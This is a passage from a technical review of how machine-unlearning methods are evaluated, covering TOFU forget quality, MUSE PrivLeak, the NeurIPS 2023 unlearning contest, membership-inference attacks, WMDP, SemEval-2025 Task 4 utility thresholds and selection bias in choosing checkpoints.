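The number of questions, n, multiplies the squared gap, so the same gap becomes much less likely to arise by chance as n grows. TOFU has 20 questions for each author and asks models to forget 2, 10 or 20 of its 200 authors. The table uses a gap of 0.15, meaning the two shares differ by 15 percentage points at some value of the truth ratio. Its last column gives the largest gap that still passes at the 0.05 level.

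| Split | Questions | p-value when D = 0.15 | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | 0.02 | 0.135 |
| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |

A method that produces the same gap on every split therefore passes on the 1% split but fails on the 5% and 10% splits. A reader who saw only the p-values might conclude that the method stops working on larger forget sets.

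Something similar happened in *DP2Unlearning*. After gradient ascent on Llama 2, forget quality was 0.7659 at the 1% split, 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ at 5% and 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 10%. The first p-value is exactly what the test returns for a gap of 0.15 with 40 questions, and the other two correspond to gaps of about 0.28 and 0.29. The gap roughly doubled between the 1% and 5% splits. It barely changed between 5% and 10%, but the p-value fell by another eight orders of magnitude. With only 40 questions, gaps of 0.28 and 0.29 would also have passed. Al Mahmud and colleagues conclude that approximate methods are especially unreliable when there is more data to forget, but some of the decline they report comes from the larger number of questions.

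All three of those gradient ascent models had a utility of 0. The truth ratio does not depend on whether a model can still write a sentence, so a broken model can pass the test. It presumably passes because it assigns similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, which puts its truth ratios near 1. A retrained model probably does not favor the true answer much either.

This also happens outside the 40-question split. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran TOFU on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged five trials. At the 5% split, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set, had a forget quality of 0.532 and a utility of 0.000. A method that trains the model to say it doesn't know had almost the same forget quality, 0.535, but a utility of 0.545. At the 10% split, RMU again had no utility, and its forget quality was only 0.001. Block and colleagues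 gave forget quality priority when they tuned each method because tuning for utility could simply return the original model. That concern is reasonable, but giving forget quality priority also allows the tuning to select a destroyed model.

With 4,000 questions, by contrast, a model would fail the test over a gap only slightly above 0.03, which may be too small to matter. To show that two models are close, researchers would have to name the largest gap they would tolerate and then test whether the true gap is smaller. An easier improvement would be to publish D alongside the p-value, which would let readers compare splits of different sizes. It would also discourage researchers from reporting whichever epoch had the best p-value, because a gap of 0.15 looks less impressive than a forget quality of 0.76.

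### The choice of reference answers

Forget quality also depends on the wording of the correct answer. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget TOFU's 1% split and reported the logarithm of forget quality, for which values nearer to 0 are better. Unlearning raised it from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like substantial progress. Yet in their examples the model still recited the forgotten answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the figure fell to −31.05. (They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions such a logarithm cannot go below about −22.7, so the scale is uncertain. The direction of the change is not.)

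Maini and colleagues chose paraphrases to detect knowledge that survives in other words. But as the result above shows, a model can lose the paraphrase and keep the memorised sentence. Testing both the paraphrase and the original wording would catch this case, but Cho and colleagues point out that forgotten content can resurface in many forms, and no fixed list of answers covers them all.

Their alternative, FADE, lets each model supply the answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from the retrained model R and measure how much less likely those answers are under the unlearned model U. Then they do the same in reverse:

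FADE = E_R[log(p_R(x)/p_U(x))] + E_U[log(p_U(x)/p_R(x))]

The subscript on E shows which model generated the answers x, and p_R and p_U are the probabilities that the two models assign to them. Identical models score 0. Even two retrained models differ because of randomness in training, so Cho and colleagues also plot that difference as a baseline. By this measure, many methods that improved forget quality ended up further from the retrained model than the original model was. A method that produces gibberish would score very badly, because a retrained model assigns gibberish a very low probability.

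### PrivLeak

To measure privacy leakage in MUSE, Shi and colleagues score each passage by how well the model predicts its least likely tokens, then compare forget-set passages with passages that no model trained on. The result is an AUC, which here is the probability that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0 means that forget-set passages always look more familiar, as they do to a model that has memorised them. An AUC of 1 means that they always look less familiar, as they do after severe over-unlearning. At 0.5 an attacker can only guess. The benchmark then compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

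PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC_U − AUC_R) / AUC_R

Large negative values indicate under-unlearning and large positive values over-unlearning. MUSE accepts anything from −5 to 5.

On the news articles, the original model had an AUC of 0.00 and a PrivLeak of −99.8. Gradient difference moved it almost to the opposite extreme, with an AUC of 0.99 and a PrivLeak of 108.1. Of the eight methods, plain gradient ascent had the PrivLeak closest to 0, at 5.2, which Shi and colleagues label over-unlearning because it is 0.2 outside the band. NPO was next with 24.4. Both had a utility of 0.

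Gradient ascent did well here because the model predicts everything badly, so an attacker can't tell forget-set passages from unseen ones. Its AUC was 0.50, and the retrained model's was 0.48. If the standard is unseen data, where the attacker can only guess and the AUC should be 0.50, the gradient ascent model beats the retrained one. It narrowly fails if the standard is the retrained model, and neither comparison shows that the model is useless.

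On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent again left no recall and no utility, but its PrivLeak was −25.0, which counts as under-unlearning. By these scores, gradient ascent removed too much news and too little Harry Potter, which makes little sense when the resulting models can answer no questions about either. The retrained model's AUC may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues note that this AUC can move away from 0.5 when the forget set and the unseen text differ for reasons unrelated to training. If it is well above 0.5 on the books, a broken model that treats all passages alike will have a lower AUC, about 0.5, and will appear to have forgotten too little.

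### A contest with hundreds of retrained models

Retraining a model with another random seed would give slightly different outputs, so even a perfectly unlearned model should be expected to differ somewhat from any one retrained model. The organisers of an unlearning contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference therefore compared distributions of models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, in which 1,121 teams tried to make an age-estimating classifier forget some of the people whose photographs it was trained on.

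The scoring rests on a formal definition. An unlearning method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

- Pr[retrained model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in S] + δ
- Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

When ε and δ are both close to 0, the two kinds of model are almost impossible to tell apart. Nobody can check every set of models, so the organisers estimated ε from attacks:

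1. Run the method 512 times to produce 512 unlearned models, and train 512 models without the forget set.
2. For each forgotten image, record every model's confidence in the correct age group.
3. Try many simple rules for telling the unlearned models' outputs from the retrained models' outputs, such as a single cut-off or a range between two cut-offs.
4. Keep the most successful rule for that image and convert its error rates into a value of ε.

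If a is the share of retrained models that the rule mistakes for unlearned ones, and b the share of unlearned models that it mistakes for retrained ones, the estimate is

ε = max{log((1 − δ − a)/b), log((1 − δ − b)/a)}

With δ close to 0, a rule that is wrong 40% of the time in both directions gives an ε of about 0.41, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time gives about 2.2. The points an image earns halve with each 0.5 step in ε, so an image with the higher ε would earn a sixteenth as much as one with the lower. The forgetting score F is the average over all forgotten images. The range rule matters because some methods produce outputs bunched much more tightly than the retrained models' outputs, which a single cut-off in the middle would miss.

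The final score also takes account of utility:

Final score = F × (retain accuracy of U / retain accuracy of R) × (test accuracy of U / test accuracy of R)

A method keeps 85.5% of its forgetting score if its models retain 95% of the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set and 90% of it on test images. A model with no accuracy scores 0, so a completely collapsed model cannot win here, although it can pass TOFU's test. In practice, the utility adjustment lowered the score of the entry with the best forgetting score more than that of any other entry. That entry had reset 99% of the weights in its main layers before retraining on the retain set.

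To guard against gaming, the organisers also hid the photographs, the models and their choice of attacks from participants. They based the final ranking on a new division into forget and retain sets, so a team could not win by fitting its method to the public leaderboard scores. Triantafillou and colleagues still caution, when comparing the leading entries with earlier methods, that the teams had spent the contest improving this particular score, while the inventors of the earlier methods may have had other aims.

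The contest data also allowed a test of the *accuracy gap*, a measure that needs much less computation. It is the difference between an unlearned and a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, and Triantafillou and colleagues believe it is the most widely used measure in the field. Simple fine-tuning on the retain set did badly by both measures, with a forget-set accuracy of 93.6% compared with 85.6% for retraining. But several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. Accuracy is an average, so it hides differences between individual images. It also doesn't measure confidence, and an unlearned model may give a correct answer with a confidence that no retrained model would have.

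The most rigorous version of this evaluation in the later analysis requires 20,480 retrained models, because it runs 20 repetitions with 1,024 fresh models of each kind. Versions that reuse models need less computation, and they gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order. The contest used the version that needs the least computation, which underestimated one of the leading entries. That version started all its unlearned models from the same original model, and the entry added no noise of its own, so the entry's outputs probably covered too little of the range that retraining produces.

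### One attacker for each example

Most unlearning papers use one attacker for the whole forget set, which is a weaker membership test than the contest's. Such an attacker might learn that a loss below some value suggests membership. But some examples have low loss even on models that never trained on them, and others have high loss even on models that did, so a single cut-off misclassifies both. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue for giving every example its own attacker in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*.

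They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. For each image, the attacker takes 128 models that unlearned it and 128 that never trained on it, fits a bell curve to each group's outputs, and checks under which curve the output of the model under attack is more likely. If unlearning were perfect, the two curves would coincide and the attacker would be right half the time.

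Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, one of which was SCRUB, the common attacker's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to success because guessing would be right 50% of the time. But individual attackers' advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so a result of 54% from the common attacker would correspond to 58% to 62% from individual ones.

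The results for individual attackers also show harm that is not visible in the average. Every method made some of the forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. One method, which combines gradient ascent with retain-set training, also made the attack work better on nearly 70% of the images in the retain set, so one person's unlearning request can reduce other people's privacy.

Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2 on several kinds of text, including random strings, and then tried to make it unlearn them by training it on the remaining data. An attack that tries to identify the random strings was least successful after two epochs of this training. It improved from the third epoch, and by the tenth it worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the model's losses on the strings had become so large that they stood out. Someone who reported only the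 tenth epoch would conclude that the method does nothing.

The researchers then tried stopping each example separately, dropping it from training once its loss reached the average for models that had never seen it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Losses on many of the dropped examples kept rising, probably because the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string. This is the missing targets problem again, and it shows that knowing each example's target loss is not enough if training on one example changes the loss on others.

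A common attacker may be good enough for ranking unlearning methods, because it needs fewer retrained models than individual attackers do and the order of the methods was similar under both. It cannot support a claim that people's data is safe. Even the stronger attack, which uses individual attackers, gives only a lower bound on the risk. It assumes that the model's outputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, so an unlearning method that produced a different distribution could defeat it without protecting anyone from a better-designed attack.

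### Chance accuracy and hazardous knowledge

Researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model often aim to make it unable to help with a weapon, regardless of which training documents it learned from. Rezaei and colleagues call this concept-level unlearning and distinguish it from data-level unlearning, which aims to undo the influence of particular training examples. The standard test is WMDP, which *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists as a benchmark for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Its questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random will score about 25%.

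On a test like this, the target score is the 25% expected from guessing, not zero. A model that scored 5% would be avoiding the correct answers far more often than a guesser would, so it must still have information about which answers are correct. Anyone could recover much of that information by ruling out the option the model chose. With 1,000 questions, the standard error for a guesser is about 1.4 percentage points, so scores between roughly 22% and 28% are consistent with guessing.

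Chance accuracy can conflict with the retrained standard. Suppose a model retrained without any documents on dangerous pathogens scores 40% on the biology questions (an invented figure) because it can work out some answers from ordinary textbooks. An unlearned model that also scores 40% meets the retrained standard, but by the chance standard it still has 15 points of hazardous knowledge to lose. Removing that knowledge may damage the ordinary biology behind it, damage that no data-deletion request would require.

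A score at chance is also weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. On four-option questions, a model that always picks the first option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, and so will a model that can no longer process the question. A ruined model can therefore reach chance accuracy, just as it can reach a high forget quality. A model may also fail on multiple-choice questions and still explain the same material when asked in another way.

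### The case for and against retraining as the standard

The main argument for comparing with a model retrained without the forget set is that it gives unlearning a definite target, which a method can miss by forgetting too little or too much. The retrained model shows how many answers a model can still guess and how high its losses on the forget set should be. It has also learned from all the other data, so a method that matched it everywhere could not have destroyed the model's utility. The broken models that pass TOFU's test match the retrained model only on a narrow measurement.

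But retraining a large model from scratch to serve as the reference is prohibitively expensive. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Benchmarks avoid this expense by adding the facts to be forgotten in a short, final round of fine-tuning. Al Mahmud and colleagues say they could not afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they use "retraining" to mean fine-tuning an existing model on the retain set alone. This works for facts about authors invented for the benchmark, but not for knowledge that a model picked up from documents scattered throughout its original training.

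Even a retrained model would not allow an exact comparison. Block and colleagues note that the exact distance between two language models' output distributions is impossible to compute in practice, because there are too many possible inputs. Researchers therefore have to rely on tests such as forget quality and membership inference, with the weaknesses described above. Triantafillou and colleagues add that an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless a method tested once can be trusted on new forget sets. When they applied the contest's leading methods to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, some still beat the earlier methods and some did not.

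The other objection is that matching a retrained model may be the wrong goal. Al Mahmud and colleagues argue that European data-protection law is satisfied once personal data is no longer personal, and that copyright law is satisfied if the model cannot reproduce a text word for word, so complete removal goes further than the law requires. For dangerous knowledge, matching a retrained model may not be enough, because that model could still deduce a step in building a weapon from the documents that remained.

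For some unlearning goals, no retrained model is a suitable reference. Shao and colleagues built a benchmark with two kinds of request across ten languages. For the first, a model must forget a fact in every language, and they fine-tuned a reference model without that fact. For the second, the model must forget the fact in one language and keep it in the other nine. A reference model trained on the fact in those nine languages may also know it in the tenth, while one trained on it in none of them lacks knowledge that the unlearned model should keep. Shao and colleagues therefore omit the retrained model for these requests and directly measure whether the fact remains accessible in each language.

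## How much lost capability is allowed

A ruined model can pass TOFU's forget-quality test and reach chance accuracy on questions about weapons, so evaluators have to bring utility into the result somehow. There are three common ways:

- A *pass mark* disqualifies any model whose utility is below a set level. Utility above that level has no effect on the ranking, so a method can give up everything down to the mark at no cost.
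- An *average* adds utility to the other scores. A method can give up any amount of utility if it gains more elsewhere.
- A *multiplier* scales the forgetting score by the share of utility that remains, as in the NeurIPS contest, so losing 10% of the utility costs 10% of the score.

SemEval-2025 Task 4 combined an average with a pass mark, and the pass mark decided who won.

### The contest

Ramakrishna and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise 1,387 short documents. These were stories written by another AI model, biographies of invented people with made-up phone numbers and addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. About half of each kind belonged to the forget set and the rest to the retain set.

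Teams developed their methods on a public part of the data and then submitted code, which the organisers ran on a hidden part. If the organisers had released the hidden data, a team could have trained a fresh model on the retain set alone and presented it as an unlearned one. Each team could submit up to five programs, and the organisers counted only the best one that finished within a time limit and kept enough utility. The contest drew more than 100 submissions from 26 teams.

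The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

Final score = (T + M + U) / 3

- T, the task aggregate, is the harmonic mean of 12 results. For each kind of document, in both the forget set and the retain set, the model has to continue passages and answer questions. Forget-set results count in reverse, so 1 is always the best result.
- M = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5| is the membership inference score. It is 1 if an attacker can only guess, and 0 if the attacker can perfectly separate forget-set texts from unseen ones.
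- U is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

For the 7B model, the organisers also required an MMLU score above 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's 0.494. They set this threshold to exclude trivial methods such as gradient ascent, which can score well on T or M even when they ruin the model's general capabilities.

### What utility is worth in an average

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25. The original 7B model scored only 0.244 higher. After division by three, that gap is worth 0.08 of the final score, while the membership-attack score M is worth up to 0.33. Without the pass mark, a method could destroy the model's general knowledge and more than make up for the lost points by confusing the membership attacker.

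Among the contest's baselines, gradient ascent scored higher than NPO despite losing more general knowledge. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) lists an overall score of 0.394 for gradient ascent, with a T of 0, an M of 0.912 and an MMLU score of 0.269. NPO kept most of the model's general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 0.463, but scored 0.188 overall. Gradient ascent would also have beaten the official fourth-placed team, Mr. Snuffleupagus, which scored 0.376 with an MMLU score of 0.485.

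*NeuroReset* (Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that came close to plain gradient ascent, with three epochs of forgetting followed by three on the retain set. The 7B model scored 0.420, mostly because its M was 0.876. Its T was 0.152, and its MMLU score was 0.232, slightly worse than guessing. The team received an honorary mention instead of a place in the ranking.

Agrawal and Huang's team, SHA256, had the highest 7B score of any published entry. Their method trains only the model's first few layers, where their experiments had located the memorised facts. The table compares their entry with that of the official winner, AILS-NTUA.

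| Team | T | M | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |

SHA256 gained 0.184 on T and M together and lost 0.168 on MMLU, which put it narrowly ahead. The organisers disqualified it because its MMLU score was far below the 0.371 threshold.

The length of the run may have caused part of the damage. Agrawal and Huang say the final evaluation used about twice as much data as the public set, and they suspect their method overfitted to it. When they trained the same layers for eight epochs on the public data, MMLU was still 0.410, well above the pass mark. Each epoch on the larger set also meant more updates, so code that preserved enough capability during development could damage the model too much in the contest.

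### The ranking at other pass marks

A pass mark of 75% was reasonable, but other round numbers would have been too. The table shows who would have won at different pass marks, based on the published 7B scores and assuming every team would have submitted the same entry.

| Pass mark | MMLU required | Winner | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the original | 0.247 | SHA256 | 0.711 |
| 75% (official) | 0.371 | AILS-NTUA | 0.706 |
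| 90% | 0.445 | ZJUKLAB | 0.487 |
| 98% | 0.484 | Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.376 |

AILS-NTUA wins at any pass mark from 56% to 89%, so its win does not depend on setting the mark at exactly 75%. At 90% it misses the pass mark by less than 0.002, and the winning score falls from 0.706 to 0.487. Agrawal and Huang give the original model's MMLU score as 0.509 instead of 0.494, but using their figure does not change the winner at 50%, 75% or 90%.

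Teams would have responded to a different rule. With a pass mark of 90%, AILS-NTUA could probably have stopped slightly earlier and kept most of its lead. Under the best-of-five rule, a lower mark might also have let through a more aggressive program that a team had already submitted. The recalculation therefore shows how much the mark mattered for these entries, not who would have won a contest with different rules.

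Second place was also less secure than it looks in the table. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report a final score of 0.806 for their method on the public data, but it scored 0.487 in the contest. T and MMLU were similar in both cases, while M fell from 0.997 to 0.048. They suggest that differences between the two datasets may explain the drop. Because M can vary this much, it influences an average far more than MMLU does.

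Expressing the pass mark as a percentage of the original score makes it look stricter than it is. Random guessing would score 0.25, so only the remaining 0.244 of the original 0.494 can reflect knowledge. A model that scores 0.371, the official pass mark, has lost half of that margin over guessing. A 50% mark would be 0.247, which a random guesser would be expected to pass. SHA256's score of 0.275 is 56% of the original score but only 10% of the original margin.

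### Did teams tune to the mark?

In the organisers' chart of the 7B results, MMLU scores form two clusters, one on each side of the pass mark, with most submissions above it. Ramakrishna and colleagues read this as a sign that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before MMLU fell too low.

That is plausible, but the clusters could have other causes. Unlearning often damages a model abruptly, which would leave few entries in the middle. The best-of-five rule also favours passing entries, because a team's failed programs drop out if any of its others passed. And the leading teams seem to have kept a safe distance from the mark rather than giving up as much utility as it allowed. The lowest MMLU score among the official top five was 0.436, so all of them could have given up more utility for a better score elsewhere. They may have left a margin because they could not see how their code would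 behave on the hidden data.

A team could still have exploited the rule by using its five submissions for versions of one method, from gentle to aggressive, and letting the organisers find the most aggressive one that passed.

### The track without a pass mark

The organisers set no pass mark for the 1B model because its original MMLU score was already close to chance. Agrawal and Huang put that score at about 0.27, so a pass mark of 75% would be 0.20, which a model with no remaining capability would normally exceed by guessing.

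The top five entries in this track had MMLU scores between 0.242 and 0.250. Utility made up a third of the final score, but this range changed the final score by less than 0.003, so utility had almost no influence on the order. AILS-NTUA won again with a final score of 0.688, and SHA256 came second with 0.652. Agrawal and Huang say that their 1B model kept 88% of its baseline MMLU accuracy, but its score of 0.243 is no better than guessing. The original model was so weak that MMLU could not have revealed serious damage if there had been any.

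The team Atyaephyra, which used a form of NPO, took third place because it fixed a bug. The bug had made its program exit early in the 7B evaluation, where the entry did badly, presumably because the model had forgotten too little. After the fix, the team scored 0.586 in the 1B evaluation. A utility threshold does not prevent this kind of error, because a run that stops too soon usually keeps its utility.

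### Utility as a multiplier

Using a multiplier would have changed the results for the 7B entries. The next table recalculates the scores again, multiplying the average of T and M by the share of MMLU performance that remains. In one column that share is relative to the original score, and in the other it is relative to the original margin over guessing.

| Entry | Average of three | Multiplied by share of score | Multiplied by share above chance |
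|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| YNU | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| NeuroReset | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

AILS-NTUA wins clearly under both multipliers, without a pass mark. But when the multiplier is a plain share of the original score, SHA256 still comes second, because a model that guesses keeps about half of that score. The multiplier pushes the scores of ruined models towards zero only if the guessing level is subtracted first. A multiplier also sets no minimum for utility, so an entry that forgets well enough can still win after losing a good deal of it.

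A harmonic mean behaves much like a multiplier, because one very low score pulls the whole result down. T, for example, is the harmonic mean of 12 task results. Mr. Snuffleupagus's results have an ordinary average of 0.56 but a T of 0.387, mainly because two retain-set results are below 0.2.

Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unbranding*, compared different ways of combining the scores. Their method, MUTE, leaves the model's weights alone and searches for a written instruction that stops it from mentioning a brand. If L is the share of brand-related answers that still give the brand away, and R the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, MUTE selects the instruction with the highest

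F = 2(1 − L)R / ((1 − L) + R)

An instruction that made the model refuse everything would have an L of 0 and an R of 0. It would score 0 on this formula, 0.5 on an ordinary average and a perfect 1 on forgetting alone.

In practice the choice of formula made little difference. Ożóg and colleagues repeated the search with an ordinary average and found slightly less brand leakage, 5.5% compared with 5.8%. When they scored forgetting alone, accuracy on general facts fell only from 55.2% to 54.6%. The selected instructions all kept at least 99% accuracy on the retain questions, so no formula had much lost utility to penalise. The formula matters most when some candidates can score higher by ruining the model, as in the SemEval contest.

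### Three thresholds from 2026

Recent papers differ even more in how much damage they allow. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, accept an unlearned model only if its perplexity is at most 10% above the original model's on both the retain set and held-out text. *ShadowBench* accepts perplexity up to 100. A third possible threshold is a minimum of 4.5 on the five-point scale that Ożóg and colleagues use, where an AI judge rates how coherent and usable the model's answers are. The table applies each threshold to Qwen3-8B, which both *ShadowBench* and *LLM Unbranding* use.

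| Threshold | Original model | Worst result allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at most 10% higher | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Perplexity below 100 | 5.0 | Just under 100, a 20-fold increase |
| Judged quality of at least 4.5 | 4.85 | 4.5, a decrease of 7% |

*ShadowBench* published results for all 27 checkpoints it saved from Qwen3-8B, and only eight of them would meet the 10% limit. The model's perplexity on facts about the target, Elon Musk, was 2.53 before unlearning and is at most 2.59 in those eight, so they have forgotten almost nothing. The three checkpoints that the paper selected, one for each method, had perplexities of 70, 128 and 2,531 on those facts, but their perplexity on general text was 2.3 to 6.8 times the original. With the 10% limit, the paper would have had hardly any unlearning to study.

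The perplexity limit of 100 also had little effect on which checkpoints were selected. *ShadowBench* says it chose the passing checkpoint with the highest perplexity on the forget set. For gradient difference, that would be the third epoch at the highest learning rate, with a forget-set perplexity of 4,472 and a general perplexity of only 13.7. The paper instead reports the second epoch and describes the third as a catastrophic collapse. Its rules also exclude checkpoints that produce broken text, and that must be why the third epoch was rejected, since it passed the perplexity limit.

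A 10% limit on lost capability can be met, though perhaps not with the approximate methods and settings Gulati and Wunder tried. Their criteria also require a membership AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, and a rise in forget-set loss at least half as large as retraining would cause, with little change in retain-set loss. They tested SCRUB, and gradient ascent and NPO each combined with retain-set training, on a collection of scientific abstracts, and no setting met all the criteria. Models retrained without the forget set met all of them in all three runs.

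Gulati and Wunder also require a single checkpoint to meet every criterion. In one series of tests, gradient ascent with retain-set training gave an average membership AUC close to chance at four of seven strengths, but all four failed on utility, with perplexity on the retain set between 13 and 49 million times the original. Averaging over several runs can also hide failures. At one setting, the averages met the limits for both utility and targeted forgetting, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

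The same minimum for judged quality can be strict for one model and lenient for another. The four original models in *LLM Unbranding* scored between 4.54 and 4.85, so a minimum of 4.5 would allow Mistral-7B to lose less than 1% of its quality score and Qwen3-8B to lose 7%. MUTE left the least brand leakage on both models. On Qwen3-8B it would pass, with a quality of 4.5015. On Mistral-7B it reduced leakage from 47% to 8%, but its quality of 4.12 would disqualify it, and the best remaining method would be SimNPO, with 35% leakage.

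### What one general test can miss

The SemEval pass mark depended only on MMLU, but a model could score well on MMLU without having kept the facts in the retain set. The table shows how many retain-set questions the official top five 7B entries answered correctly. The organisers' breakdown appears to swap the rows for ZJUKLAB and YNU, because each row's harmonic mean exactly matches the other team's published T, so they are switched here.

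| Team | MMLU | Stories | Invented biographies | Real biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YNU | 0.436 | 53% | 80% | 70% |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.443 | 76% | 99% | 84% |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.471 | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.481 | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.485 | 58% | 17% | 53% |

The two models with the highest MMLU scores kept the least from the retain set. Mr. Snuffleupagus's model had 98% of the original MMLU score and would have won if that had been the pass mark, but it could answer only 17% of questions about the invented people it was supposed to retain information about.

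One likely reason is that the forget and retain sets were so similar. Questions about invented people followed fixed templates, such as asking for a person's date of birth, and only the name showed whether the model should answer. Training that suppresses answers to the forget questions can easily suppress answers to the retain questions too. MMLU covers subjects that the model learned much earlier, in a different format, so the MMLU score can remain almost unchanged. The contest measured the damage to retain answers through T, but T played no part in the pass mark.

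*ShadowBench* reports a similar example, a gradient difference run that it calls a collapse. Between the second and third epochs, perplexity on general text rose only from 11.6 to 13.7, while perplexity on the retain set, which includes facts about people similar to the target, rose from 19 to 121. The original model's perplexity on the retain set was 3.2.

MMLU can also miss a loss of fluency, because a model only has to choose among four options, not write sentences. Ramakrishna and colleagues mention a report that AILS-NTUA's winning model produced garbage text for certain prompts. ZJUKLAB's team found the same problem in its own model, which often answered with a string of sixes. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it replied "6 6 6". Xu and colleagues think repeating sixes was an easy way to reduce the training loss, since the invented biographies were full of digits.

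They then wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the style of the forget set, such as "What is the capital of France?" Accuracy fell from 88% before unlearning to 35% afterwards, although the model had lost almost nothing on MMLU, the contest's measure of utility, where it still scored 0.480 in their tests. The drop is much too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions. The team chose the style most likely to expose the problem, but ordinary users might ask questions like these.

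## Choosing a checkpoint by the score that is then reported

ZJUKLAB's team discovered the damage to its model by writing new questions. Scores on questions used in choosing a checkpoint are less trustworthy, because that checkpoint may have scored highest partly by luck. If a researcher tests ten checkpoints and publishes the highest score, luck tends to inflate the published result. This is *selection bias*, and it can occur even when the researcher doesn't intend to flatter a method.

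### The best of ten equal checkpoints

Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good and would each answer 50% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 625 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 3.1 points too high. More generally,

expected exaggeration = σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(n)

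Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two checkpoints' scores, and e(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, e(n) is 1.54.

Checkpoints from one run have correlated noise because they are tested on the same questions and neighbouring ones have similar weights. If the test happens to be easy, all their scores rise together, and the same checkpoint still scores highest. The table uses a σ of 2 points.

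| Equally good checkpoints | Exaggeration, independent noise | Exaggeration, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Picking the highest score still helps, because real checkpoints also differ in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise is independent and equally large, the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints will on average score 4.4 points above the mean. Half of that lead reflects better quality and half is noise, which retesting on fresh questions removes on average.

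### Unequal searches

The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, so a method can gain an advantage only because its developers tried more of them. Suppose two methods are equally good. A team runs its rival's method once with default settings and reports the last checkpoint, then tries its own method with ten settings and ten checkpoints each and reports the best score. If the noise is independent, its own method will appear to win by 5 points. The SemEval contest limited this advantage by allowing every team five submissions.

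A method with more variable results gains more from each extra try, so giving every method the same number of candidates doesn't make a comparison entirely fair. On TOFU, *H2DF* reports an average forget-set loss of 1.595 for gradient ascent and 1.528 for its own method over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.196 and 0.049. If only the best of three seeds were published for each method, gradient ascent's lead would grow from 0.07 to about 0.19 on average. The extra forgetting would also come with worse performance on the retain set, since the gradient ascent run that raised the forget-set loss raised the retain-set loss as well.

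Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization* and, in one comparison, tuned it more than their gradient ascent baselines. When the task was to forget half of TOFU's authors, NPO with retain-set training had a forget quality of about 0.001. The researchers then tuned the weight on the retain-set term. With a weight of 5, the method passed the 0.05 level, and with a weight of 12 it passed even when the forget set was 90% of the data. They conclude that only NPO-based methods work on forget sets this large, but they kept the weight at 1 for the gradient ascent baselines.

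Some of NPO's improvement is probably real. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on a smaller forget set, forget quality rose steadily up to a weight of 2 and was lower at 5, a more orderly pattern than luck would normally produce. Gradient ascent collapsed so badly in their other tests that a different weight might not have prevented this. But readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both methods had been tuned with the same search.

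### The epoch with the highest p-value

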